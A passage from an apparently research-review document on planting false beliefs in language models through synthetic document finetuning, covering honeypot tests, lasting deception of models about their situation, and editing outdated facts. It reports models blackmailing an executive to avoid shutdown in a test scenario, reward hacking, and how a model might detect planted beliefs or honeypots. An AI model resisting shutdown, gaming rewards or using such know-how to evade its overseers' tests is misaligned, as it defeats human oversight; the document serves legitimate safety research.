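Plain SDF makes models too likely to bring up the planted subject. One of Slocum and colleagues' models, trained on a false story about the drug Relyvrio, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Some models could also name the planted subject when told that their recent training had contained something false. They named it about as often when told that the training had contained something true, so they were producing the subject readily without having recognised the falsehood. The marker and the web pages in the final recipe removed most of this effect.

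However, the models often named the planted fact when asked whether they held any surprising or unconventional beliefs, probably because their training documents contained so many words for surprise. Slocum and colleagues advise developers to make sure the documents don't present the claim as unexpected.

Researchers who use SDF for alignment tests often have the opposite problem. Their models answer direct questions about the planted fact correctly but don't use it when working through the test scenario. To make the fact more salient, the researchers leave out the precautions that Slocum and colleagues added and write documents closer to the task. If the test involves rewriting a program in TypeScript, a document about what regulators expect of such rewrites works better than one about regulators' general preferences.

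The most effective remedy found was to put the test's own prompts at the start of the training documents, but this badly damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation. It also weakens the test, since a model that recalls the fact only after seeing that exact prompt may not behave the same way in real use. More generally, the further a developer goes to make a model use a fact, the less the trained copy resembles the model the test is meant to assess.

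Some planted beliefs don't affect actions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, gig work and the overdiagnosis of disease. The training changed the sentiment of their answers to direct questions on these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in later tasks. Training on conversations in which someone expressed liberal or conservative views did change behaviour in a later task that measured gender bias.

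This seems to conflict with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose models used planted facts in code and budgets. The tasks may explain the difference. Programming a smart oven involves choosing a temperature, so the task calls for the planted fact. A belief that factory farming is cruel gives a model a reason to act differently, but the model can finish most tasks without considering it. A honeypot is more like the second case. The claim that nobody reviews certain code only gives the model an opportunity, which it may ignore because it has no bad intentions, doubts the claim or never thinks of it.

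To tell these apart, a tester needs a control task in which even a well-behaved model would use the fact. In the backdoor example, the tester could ask the model to add a private note that reviewers won't read. If the model puts the note below an "ignore" comment without being reminded of the fact, it can use the fact in that setting. If it doesn't, a clean honeypot result can't count as evidence of alignment.

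### One model for many false facts

SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts, which is slow for a tester who wants to try dozens of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training a single model to believe whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. The training data included documents about false facts and ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag. It also included documents about true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

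The test used false facts that weren't in the training data. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B used the fact without crediting the prompt 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added roughly ten percentage points.

The beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary SDF when someone argued against them. In one test, a user asked the model about the planted fact and then twice told the model it was wrong. At the end, the original model asserted the fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning its source raised the trained model's rate to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger warn that such a reward could teach a model to stop mentioning the tag without making it believe the fact any more strongly.

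They therefore examined the model with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity partway through processing into the words it is likely to output. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". Just after reading a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true fact. The trained model averaged about 0.01 for both.

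This suggests that the trained model wasn't silently marking the claim as false. But before the extra reward stage, the lens readings didn't predict which facts the model would hold on to when challenged, so a low reading doesn't reliably show that a particular belief will last through a test.

The results were less convincing for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training, it acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of responses did so without crediting the prompt. It had mostly learned to follow the tag. This is a serious weakness for a honeypot, because a model that can trace a claim to its source can also reason about why someone put it there.

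### First trials in an alignment test

Sutradhar and Roger then tried the method, with the extra reward stage, in a known blackmail scenario. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. It learns from its inbox that an executive called Kyle will shut it down at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. The test is whether the model uses the affair to put pressure on him. The 8-billion-parameter model almost never did, so the results come from the 27-billion-parameter one.

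The researchers first hoped to make the model less suspicious that it was being tested, but it voiced this suspicion in only 5 of 120 runs at baseline. They then added a claim that the scenario was real and involved a live company mailbox.

| Where the claim appeared | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13 of 120 |
| In the special tag | 8 of 120 |
| In the ordinary system prompt | 13 of 120 |
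| In the user's message | 20 of 120 |

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The tag also did no better at giving the model a goal. Telling Alex to put business results above ethical concerns raised blackmail from 11 of 60 runs to 23 when the instruction was in the system prompt, but only to 14 when it was in the tag.

These trials weren't a strong test of the method. Implanting a belief that the scenario is real can't change much in a model that rarely doubts it, and smaller models often go along with whatever a system prompt claims. Sutradhar and Roger measured whether the model's behaviour changed, and they don't say that it believed the facts about its own situation.

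More worryingly, the training itself reduced blackmail. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model blackmailed in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained one in 33. A developer who used the trained copy to learn about the original would have greatly underestimated how often the original blackmails, whatever either copy believed. Ordinary SDF has side effects too. When Sutradhar and Roger asked whether invented things such as the "Ondari River" were real, the original 8-billion-parameter model gave "real" an average probability of under 1%. For models trained by SDF on a single false fact, the average was 34%.

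### When a prompt is enough

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the tester examines the same model that people will use. It also costs almost nothing and takes minutes to change. Wang and colleagues found that a system prompt describing the false world matched or beat SDF training on their belief tests, except for the more implausible facts, where it did much worse.

It makes sense to try giving the model the false claim in a prompt first, and to train the model on it only if that fails. A prompt is probably enough if the claim is plausible, the test is short, nothing in the scenario invites the model to question the claim, and the model's reasoning shows no sign of doubt. Prompted models can use a claim well in a task even if they would abandon it in an argument about whether it is true, and many honeypots don't involve such an argument.

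SDF is worth the effort when the model is likely to examine the claim before it acts, as a capable model with something to hide probably will. A prompt also has to state the claim openly, and a system prompt that mentions that nobody monitors a certain channel looks like bait. After SDF, the model can recall the claim without the scenario mentioning it. Combining SDF with a prompt isn't clearly better. Slocum and colleagues found that adding a persuasive prompt to an SDF model brought no reliable gain and considerably weakened belief in the egregious facts.

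### A checklist for a honeypot belief

A planted belief is good enough for a honeypot if the tester can answer yes to these questions:

1. **Does a model that wants to misbehave take the bait?** Give a copy malicious instructions, or train it to have a hidden aim, and count how often the trap catches it.
2. **Does a harmless model leave the bait alone?** Otherwise the visible action doesn't reveal misalignment.
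3. **Does the fact come to mind in the test setting?** Use a control task in which a well-behaved model would also need it, and don't remind the model of it.
4. **Does the model keep acting on the claim when it thinks for as long as the test allows?** Include any contrary evidence that it could come across in the scenario, and check its reasoning for suspicion or for references to the prompt.
5. **Does the trained copy otherwise behave like the original?** Run both through similar scenarios that don't depend on the planted claim.

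The belief doesn't have to survive retraining, fool an adversarial probe or last beyond the final run.

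## False beliefs about a model's own situation that must last

A honeypot belief only has to last until the test ends, and the developer can then discard the copy that holds it. Wang and colleagues also suggest a more ambitious use, in which a developer who suspects that a model is misaligned could give it false beliefs about its own circumstances and leave them in place while people use the model. As a harmless example, a model running in Canada might believe it runs in Norway. If it ever worked against its developers, it would plan using that false belief, and one wrong assumption can make a plan with many steps fail.

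For this to work, the model has to use the false belief the way it uses its other knowledge, for months or years, on tasks that nobody chose with the belief in mind.

### Why a lasting belief is harder to maintain

In a honeypot test, the tester controls what the model reads, but a deployed model may search the web, open company files and talk to thousands of people. A deployed model that falsely believes it is in Norway will come across time stamps, invoices and public holidays that don't fit. A misaligned model also has more reason to check this belief than a belief about whether a golfer turned down a move to another league, because its plans depend on its circumstances.

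Small risks add up, as they do with repeated jailbreak attempts. If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding and accepting the truth during each long task, it will almost certainly do so at least once in 5,000 tasks. How much that matters depends on whether the discovery spreads. A model usually starts each conversation from the same weights with no memory of earlier ones, so the discovery normally ends with the conversation. But one discovery could reach every copy of the model if copies can leave notes for each other, or if the developer trains the next version on transcripts.

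The model may also know that developers plant beliefs, because researchers have published descriptions of SDF and later models will learn from them. Slocum and colleagues tested whether this knowledge weakens planted beliefs. They trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' account of the method before planting false facts in it, and separately put the account in the prompt of a model that already held the false facts. Neither change weakened the beliefs. They also began each training document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, which weakened belief only in the egregious falsehoods.

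Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt called certain claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model didn't believe the claims. They infer that a model could avoid adopting a false belief by deciding to role-play during training. Their models didn't do this without the instruction, but a more capable model that recognised the purpose of the training documents might.

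### Training a model to sort its own facts

Roger, one of Wang's co-authors, thought their behavioural tests were decent evidence of what the models of 2025 believed. He doubted that such tests would be trustworthy for powerful models that understand their own situation, and proposed a stricter one:

1. Teach the model 100 false facts.
2. Train it to tell true facts from false ones, using 50 of the false facts and giving it the right answers.
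3. See whether it can sort the other 50.

The test uses the same logic as Deeb and Roger's test for removal. They retrained a model on some facts to see whether others came back. As with the adversarial probes, some of the true facts should also come from synthetic documents, so that the falsehoods can't be identified by their source.

Suppose the final step uses 50 planted falsehoods and 50 true facts, so random guessing would score about 50%. The scores below are invented.

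| | Score before training on the labelled facts | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 53% |
| Model B | 50% | 90% |

Before the training, both models call all 100 statements true, so each is right about the 50 that are true. Someone who only asked them questions would conclude that they believed the falsehoods equally. The training reveals that Model B had information that separates the true statements from the false ones. Model A's score of 53% is no evidence that it had such information, because guessing on 100 statements gives a score between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time. A score near 60% would be hard to interpret, and the tester would need more statements.

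Asking a model what is true shows only how it answers that question. The model may not examine the belief, or it may have a reason to hide its doubts. Training, by contrast, rewards the model for using whatever clues it has, and Roger argues that a few labelled examples are very effective at making a model really try.

Training recovered the right answers from the models that Roger and Deeb had taught wrong ones, and Roger expected Wang and colleagues' 2025 models to fail the same test. Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test with adversarial probes, which only the most plausible falsehoods passed. Even those might fail Roger's test, because training the whole model is a stronger method than fitting a linear probe.

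A pass would be good evidence that the model can't pick out planted facts by looking inward, even with labels that it wouldn't have in deployment. But a model could pass and still learn the truth from a timestamp. The result also might not carry over from facts about baking to facts about the model's own situation, which it can check against other things it knows. A failure wouldn't prove that a deployed model could pick out planted facts, because it wouldn't have the labels.

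### The dispute over brittleness and trust

In 2025, Roger made his proposal in a public discussion of Wang and colleagues' work. The discussion began with an objection from Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, who thought planting false beliefs was broadly a bad idea. Kulveit argued that it sets models and developers against each other, makes models paranoid and distressed, and is brittle. Members of the Soviet Communist Party learned the claims in *Pravda* and repeated them when required, but didn't necessarily believe them. A model might likewise repeat planted facts while some deeper part of it detected that the documents sounded synthetic, and reflection could then expose the lies.

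Samuel Marks, another co-author, replied that the first two objections apply to widely deployed models but not to research. For deployed models, he favoured telling the model about the technique, as Wang and colleagues recommend. He compared this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course contains some false information to thwart anyone who wants to build a weapon. Most students wouldn't feel especially wronged, and they could still trust the professor on other subjects.

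Marks considered it an open empirical question whether planted beliefs would be brittle. The chatbot takes up the belief from training documents that resemble web pages, without being taught to recite it. When the researchers told models about the training and asked for the truth, the models still couldn't identify which beliefs were planted.

Kulveit agreed that experiments would have to settle this, but pointed to some informal evidence. Developers have trained models to say things like "I don't have any goals", and users can sometimes lead those models to doubt such statements. Kulveit expected planted beliefs to become less stable as models get better at examining their own thinking.

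Kulveit also questioned whether developers can separate research from deployment, since a useful safety test resembles real use as closely as possible. If developers disclose planted beliefs only in real use, the model can infer from the presence or absence of a disclosure whether it is being tested. If the model can't tell, its distrust of tests will spread to real use. Marks conceded some of this. He wanted developers to be able to make promises that a model could believe, for instance in a deal where the model admits to being misaligned, but was unsure whether that trust would survive routine deception in the lab.

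The objection went further in a passage that Kulveit said AI models had mostly written. Fine-tuning is one of the few ways a developer can give a model information it trusts, so announcing that fine-tuning sometimes includes lies might lead the model to distrust everything it learns that way.

The virology comparison works less well for beliefs about a model's own situation. Students can leave virology alone and trust the professor about everything else, but a model can't set aside where it is and who it is dealing with, and it would need those facts to judge a promise. Disclosure also carries more risk here, because a model told that its developers have planted something about its circumstances has only a short list of beliefs to check. A developer who tells the model nothing avoids this risk, but gives up the honesty that Marks wanted to preserve.

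Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was enthusiastic about the research but doubted it would easily transfer to much smarter models. He thought it would be a major advance if the method became so robust on current models that even training couldn't make them tell true facts from false ones, and if the results held up as models grew. Reliably fooling moderately capable scheming models could be valuable even if the method never worked on stronger ones. Researchers can also measure progress on it now, which they can't do for many other ideas for controlling future systems.

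Another participant doubted that anyone could keep a false world consistent for long. A real fact leaves traces in documents that never state it. For example, one false claim that Wang and colleagues planted was that cakes need frozen butter. If that were true, cooks would shop differently. A developer would have to find every document in the original training text that contains such traces and rewrite it undetectably. How thorough the rewriting must be depends on how capable the model is, and this participant doubted that it could ever be thorough enough for a superintelligent model.

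### Do neighbouring beliefs change too?

A model given the false belief that it is in Norway should also have matching beliefs about its time zone, its electricity supply and the laws that apply to it. Otherwise, it could notice the contradictions.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports an experiment on this with two small Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. A probe estimated the probability each model assigned to various statements before and after SDF. Each planted falsehood had 20 related statements that it should make more likely. For example, the claim that astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 makes it more likely that schools have updated their science lessons. The table gives the results for the larger model.

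| Planted falsehood | Belief in it, before and after | Average belief in related statements, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bakers make cakes in absurd ways, such as with frozen butter | 0.09, then 0.47 | 0.47, then 0.45 |
| Astronomers found a second Makemake in 2024 | 0.85, then 0.94 | 0.68, then 0.62 |
| The results of sums depend on where you are | 0.40, then 0.94 | 0.44, then 0.60 |

In the larger model, the planted belief grew stronger in all three cases, but related beliefs grew stronger in only one. In the smaller model, related beliefs grew stronger in all three, but so did some unrelated ones. The change was more precise in the larger model, which left its false belief more isolated from related beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that much larger models did use planted facts in indirect reasoning, so this isolation may be partly a limitation of small models or of probes.

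The experiment also tested whether firm beliefs resist change. Related statements with starting probabilities near 0 or 1 moved more than those near 0.5, usually towards the middle. This is compatible with the finding that implausible facts are the hardest to plant, because a large shift doesn't necessarily produce a belief. The cake falsehood rose by 0.38 and still ended below 0.5. When a belief has to last, its final probability matters more than how far it moved.

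After SDF, the probe also separated ordinary true statements from false ones less clearly. In the larger model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings or helpful conversations left the gap almost unchanged. But training on correct maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content may not be the only cause.

### Damage to a model's sense of what is real

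A deployed model has to stay useful, so side effects matter more than they do in a copy made for one test. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that SDF can make models treat unrelated invented things as real, which they call reality drift. They used SDF documents that mentioned invented companies to teach Qwen3-14B hidden behaviours. On average, the trained models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 1% for the original model.

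They suspected that the damage came from applying SDF to a finished chatbot. Developers make a chatbot by taking a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and post-training it to follow instructions and behave well. SDF on the finished model may disturb what post-training taught it. Their alternative, called grafting, trains the base model on the synthetic documents, records how its weights change, and adds that change to the chatbot:

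θ_grafted = θ_post + Δ_SDF,

where θ_post is the chatbot's weights and Δ_SDF is the change learned on the base model.

They also compared the two methods on five false facts. In the table below, separation is how much more likely the model thinks real things are to be real than made-up ones. Decisiveness measures how consistent the model's preferences are. It is the average of |2P − 1| over many pairs of items, where P is the probability that the model prefers one item to the other. A model that chooses at random scores 0. All figures are out of 100.

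| | Belief in the planted facts | General ability | Separation | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the chatbot | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting avoided most of the damage but instilled the beliefs somewhat less strongly. The weaker belief doesn't explain the reduced damage, because at an earlier stage of ordinary SDF, with belief at 84.2, the model was about as damaged as at the final stage. The document marker that Slocum and colleagues recommend also removed much of the reality drift in the models with hidden behaviours, though it made them express those behaviours less.

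These results make it more realistic to plant a belief in a model that people will use. Nutter and colleagues measured how strongly the model held the belief and what else changed, but they didn't test whether the belief would survive months of contrary evidence.

### Does a planted belief survive later training?

Developers keep training their models, and each round could weaken a planted belief or change its effects. Wang and colleagues found that unrelated maths training left planted beliefs intact. Jose and Stastny (2026) set a harder test in *Shallow Beliefs* by examining whether a planted belief would control what a model learned from later training.

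A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by cheating, for instance by making a program exit before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this sometimes become misaligned in unrelated ways too. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

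The model seemed to believe the documents. It defended their claims in debates, applied them to related tasks and approved of its own cheating. After being rewarded for cheating on coding problems, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't read the documents. Over several runs, its misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. Telling the other model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable did prevent the harm.

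Jose and Stastny's second experiment worked. They wrote documents claiming that models which cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences, a link the model had no prior reason to make. After the same training in cheating, the model judged actions by their consequences far more often. They conclude that SDF can add a new association that shapes later learning, but at this scale can't reliably override an old one. They tested one model and one kind of cheating, and using more documents might work better.

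By this reasoning, a narrow claim about one data centre is a better candidate for a lasting false belief than a claim that contradicts what the model has read about how AI companies work. The result also matters for testing, because a model can pass every behavioural test of a belief and still learn from later training as if it didn't hold that belief.

Nutter and colleagues found that later training can weaken the effects of documents about values. They studied 120-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on documents about good conduct before post-training. Those researchers had reported no blackmail in a test scenario at that stage, compared with 19% for similar models without the documents. After post-training, Nutter and colleagues measured blackmail rates of 32.5% with the documents and 45% without them. When they instead grafted the change from the documents onto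 the fully trained model, it blackmailed in only 0.2% of runs. A developer could therefore plant a belief last, and perhaps again after each update. In another test, one graft worked on every later version of a model. Further training after the graft might still weaken it, but they didn't test this.

### When a model half believes

A failed attempt to plant a belief may be worse than none. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B to assert false versions of 12 real events, one at a time. They then used a probe to measure how far each model still believed the truth:

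surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of planted ones) / spread of scores on unrelated statements.

All the models asserted the falsehood. The more a model still believed the truth, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The answers in the training data were generated either by instructing a model to assert the falsehood or by describing a coherent world in which it was true. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

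The two versions also differed in other ways, and they produced different amounts of misalignment even when the same level of belief survived. The study used questions and answers, not SDF. But if the pattern holds for SDF, a developer who plants an unconvincing belief in a model that may already be misaligned could make the model more misaligned.

### Can models notice that someone has changed them?

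Two studies from 2026 tested whether a model can detect direct interference with its internal activity. Researchers add a pattern associated with a concept, such as "apple", and ask the model whether it noticed anything. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek, Kulveit and colleagues) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied any interference, although its middle layers carried clear signs of having detected it. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

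The model could also partly identify the concept. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information, and the model achieved 1.05. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a more limited ability in two large open models, which could tell that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify it.

Both studies added a pattern for a moment, which is very different from training a belief into the weights, so neither shows that models can find planted beliefs. The studies do make Kulveit's picture more plausible, since a model can deny in its answers something that has registered in its inner layers. A model that only suspected tampering, without knowing where, would still have a reason to start checking. Sutradhar and Roger expect planting beliefs to get harder as models introspect better and notice more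 conflicts with what they know.

### Saying nothing instead of something false

A developer can also withhold the information by keeping it out of the training text and the prompt. The model then has no false belief for evidence to contradict. The developer also avoids lying to the model and risking damage to its other knowledge from SDF.

A model that knows it is missing information can still guess, prepare for several possibilities or look for clues. Suppose a plan works only if the model correctly identifies which of four equally likely countries it is in. If the information is withheld, the model guesses right 25% of the time. If it firmly believes a falsehood, it is never right. If it discovers that the belief was planted but not what the truth is, it can rule out one country and guess right 33% of the time. By this measure alone, planting the falsehood works better than withholding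 the information as long as the model keeps believing it more than a quarter of the time.

But a false belief has less advantage over ignorance when there are more possibilities. With 100 possible locations, an ignorant model guesses right only 1% of the time, so a false belief can lower that rate by at most one percentage point, which is too little to justify the loss of trust. A false belief is most useful when there are few possibilities, or when the developer wants the model to act confidently on the wrong one. An ignorant model may also be more cautious, because it can't tell whether a plan is safe.

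### How close present methods come

Present methods come closest to producing a lasting false belief when the claim is narrow, plausible and new to the model. Such beliefs can survive argument and some probes, and grafting can add them with less damage. None of the experiments described here followed a belief about a model's own situation through months of use. Sutradhar and Roger planted claims of this kind but don't say that their models believed them.

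A developer therefore shouldn't rely on a planted belief to keep a misaligned model safe. Other safeguards have to work even if the model knows its true situation. Withholding information is the better first step, and planting a lasting false belief would be worth considering only if similar beliefs had passed Roger's test on that model and persisted through its later training.

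## Correcting outdated facts

A correction is easier to maintain than a planted falsehood, which has to persist despite any contradicting text the model is later given. The corrected claim is true, and most new documents support it. Usually nobody is trying to recover the old answer, so a low error rate in ordinary use is enough.

Erasing the old answer would be a mistake, because it often remains true of its time. Joe Biden is no longer president of the United States, but he was in 2023, and a model that has lost this fact will get history questions wrong. Li and colleagues, who turned editing tools into unlearning tools, use the presidency to show how editing differs from unlearning. Editing changes the model's answer from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Gradient ascent, an unlearning method, makes the model produce gibberish, and an edit towards a refusal produces an apology that it can't provide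 the information. All three stop the old answer, but only replacing it gives users the current president's name.

Even a successful edit can damage the model's history, because editing methods usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with no date:

(United States, president, Joe Biden) → (United States, president, Donald Trump).

A model that learns only this may conclude that Trump was president in 2023. A dated version keeps both facts:

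(United States, president, Joe Biden, January 2021 to January 2025)
(United States, president, Donald Trump, from January 2025).

A correction has worked if the model gives the current answer by default, can still give the old answer with its dates, and updates other answers that depend on the fact. This is still replacement, because the model no longer treats the old answer as current.

### HAWK before and after its withdrawal

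HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Digital signatures let people check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender and that nobody has altered it. In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced HAWK to the third round of a competition for additional signature standards (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*).

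On July 28, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2026), they said that the obvious remedies, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

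A model whose training text ends in June 2026 needs this correction. The table below gives four questions for testing it. The third column shows the likely answers of a hypothetical model that has learned the headline "HAWK withdrawn after AI-assisted attack" but can do nothing with it except repeat it when asked about HAWK's status.

| Test question | Good answer | Headline-only model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
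| What is HAWK's status in NIST's competition? | Its designers withdrew it on July 29, 2026 | It was withdrawn after an AI-assisted attack | 1 |
| What was HAWK's status in June 2026? | It was one of nine third-round candidates | It was withdrawn after an AI-assisted attack | 0 |
| We want to build a prototype with one of NIST's third-round candidates. It must be fast and avoid floating-point arithmetic. Where should we start? | With a suitable candidate that is still in the competition | With HAWK, which is fast and needs only integer arithmetic | 0 |
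| Please review this firmware updater. (The code calls `verify_hawk512` and has the comment "NIST candidate, keep until standardised".) | The comment is out of date, and the team should plan a move to a finished standard | The code needs better error handling | 0 |

The headline-only model scores one out of four, but anyone who asked only for the current status would think the correction had worked. If 90% of the test questions asked for the current status, the same model would score about 90%. The mix of test questions should therefore match how people use the model, so a test for a coding assistant needs many more code reviews.

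The developer should also put the questions to the uncorrected model. If that model wouldn't have suggested HAWK for the prototype either, the corrected model's failure to suggest it doesn't show whether the correction worked. For the same reason, the question is about a prototype. Recommending HAWK for a finished product would have been bad advice even in June, when it was only a candidate.

The June question is tricky because two related events did happen that month. On June 25, four researchers published a different attack, which would have been far more damaging if its four assumptions had held. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, tried to implement it using AI models and traced its failure to one of those assumptions. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) gives the sequence of events. Anthropic had also told HAWK's designers about its own attack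 in June, a month before it became public. A good answer can mention these events but shouldn't date the withdrawal to June.

A correction can also be applied too broadly. The published code recovers keys only for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for researchers. The versions meant for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, are weaker than people thought but still impractical to attack. A model that takes "withdrawn" to mean "broken" might tell the firmware team that anyone can now forge its updates. It might also warn people against ML-DSA, a finished NIST standard that also relies on mathematical structures called lattices, although Anthropic says the attack doesn't apply to lattice-based cryptography in general. The consultancy Encryption Consulting advises security teams to keep moving to the finished standards.

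### How far an edit spreads

Early tests of model editing mainly checked that the edit held when the question was reworded and that unrelated answers hadn't changed. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) pointed out that changing one fact usually changes others, which they call ripple effects. For example, when the footballer Lionel Messi joined Inter Miami, the league he played in and his country of residence changed. Cohen and colleagues devised six kinds of test, which the table applies to HAWK.

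| Kind of test | HAWK question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation: does the model update facts that follow by a rule? | How many of the nine candidates did HAWK's withdrawal leave? | Eight |
| Compositionality I: can it combine the new answer with what it knows about that answer? | Is NIST still considering HAWK? | No, because it has been withdrawn |
| Compositionality II: can it reach the new answer by way of another fact? | What happened to the only lattice-based scheme in the third round? | Its designers withdrew it |
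| Subject aliasing: does the change apply under another name? | Is the "Hawk" lattice signature scheme from 2022 still a candidate? | No |
| Preservation: do other correct answers to the same question survive? | Which other schemes reached the third round? | The same eight as before |
| Relation specificity: do unaffected facts about the subject survive? | How long is a HAWK signature? | Still 555 bytes |

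Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on models ranging from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They counted only edits that worked on the direct question and test questions that drew on facts the model already knew. Even so, average accuracy was 38–66%. The edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject, but with GPT-2, accuracy on the compositionality questions was only 14–39%.

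Well-known subjects were harder in one respect, logical generalisation. After editing with a method called ROME, the model GPT-J passed 53.8% of these tests for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, probably because more facts depend on a popular subject. This is a problem for corrections because the changes people ask about most, such as a new head of government, also have the most consequences. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and all of these models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

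When an edit failed to carry over to related facts, the model usually didn't give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 such failures of ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, declined to answer in 45% (for instance, with "unknown"), and gave another wrong answer or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5%. A tester who only looks for the old answer will therefore miss most of these failures.

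*ChainEdit* (2025) still calls logical generalisation the hardest category. None of the six tests covers what was true before the edit, so a method could pass them all even if the edited model's output says that HAWK was never a candidate.

### What counts as a correct edit

To test ripple effects, a developer has to know what should change, and this isn't always clear. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 open problems, several of which come from philosophical work on how a rational person should revise beliefs. One is that a new fact can be compatible with many possible worlds. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, for example, they could live in many other places. Similarly, HAWK's withdrawal should make NIST somewhat more likely to standardise one of the other candidates, but nobody can say exactly how much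 more likely each one is.

Another problem is that an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person who heard that HAWK was "withdrawn" would want to know when, by whom and from what, because the answers affect what they should conclude. An editing method that receives only the new word does not have this information.

Hase and colleagues also built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They trained a small model with 83 million parameters on sentences about people and things, with known links between some facts. For example, where someone studied affected their likely job. They used a separate statistical model, fitted to the same sentences, to calculate how a rational reader's beliefs should change after each edit.

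The edits succeeded every time on the direct question, but when an edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, accuracy on that question fell from 97% to 1%. For example, the model learned a person's new place of study but still predicted their old job. It also didn't reflect the edit when the same claim was put in a sentence ending in "is true". The model was too small to have basic logical skills, so a larger one might do better.

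Most editing tests also change a true answer to a false one, but a developer making a correction wants to do the opposite. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work that found planting falsehoods easier than correcting a model's mistakes. They suggest testing with events that happened after the model's training data ends. HAWK's withdrawal is one such event for a model trained up to June. These corrections may be relatively easy, since Slocum and colleagues found that claims about later events were the easiest to implant.

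### Editing under realistic conditions

By 2025, reported success rates for editing methods were about 96% on standard tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used these methods to correct questions a model had answered wrongly, and the average success rate was 38.5%.

Much of the difference came from a testing shortcut called teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that under teacher forcing, each word the model produces has no effect on the words after it. Suppose the right answer is "withdrawn in July 2026" and the edited model starts with "still". In ordinary use, it would continue from there, perhaps with "still under consideration". Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies "withdrawn" anyway and asks for the next word, so the model may complete "in July 2026" and get three of the four words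 right.

The standard tests also cut the model's answer off at the length of the right one. This hides errors that follow the right answer, as in "withdrawn in July 2026. It remains a third-round candidate." When Yang and colleagues let the models finish, scores fell most for two recent methods, GRACE and WISE, mainly because the models added wrong information after the correct answer. On Llama 2, GRACE fell from 98.3% to 1.2% and WISE from 99.8% to 21.6%.

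These two methods lower the average. The best method on Llama 2 corrected 61.1% of the errors. The best result on any of the three models was 69.1%, with ROME on Llama 3, which would still leave about three in ten outdated facts uncorrected.

In these tests each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, but a developer who maintains a model has to add corrections one after another. When Yang and colleagues edited models this way, average success dropped to about 10% after only 1,000 edits. A method that works for one correction therefore may not work for a year's worth of them, although larger models might tolerate more edits than the ones tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

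### When corrections wear off

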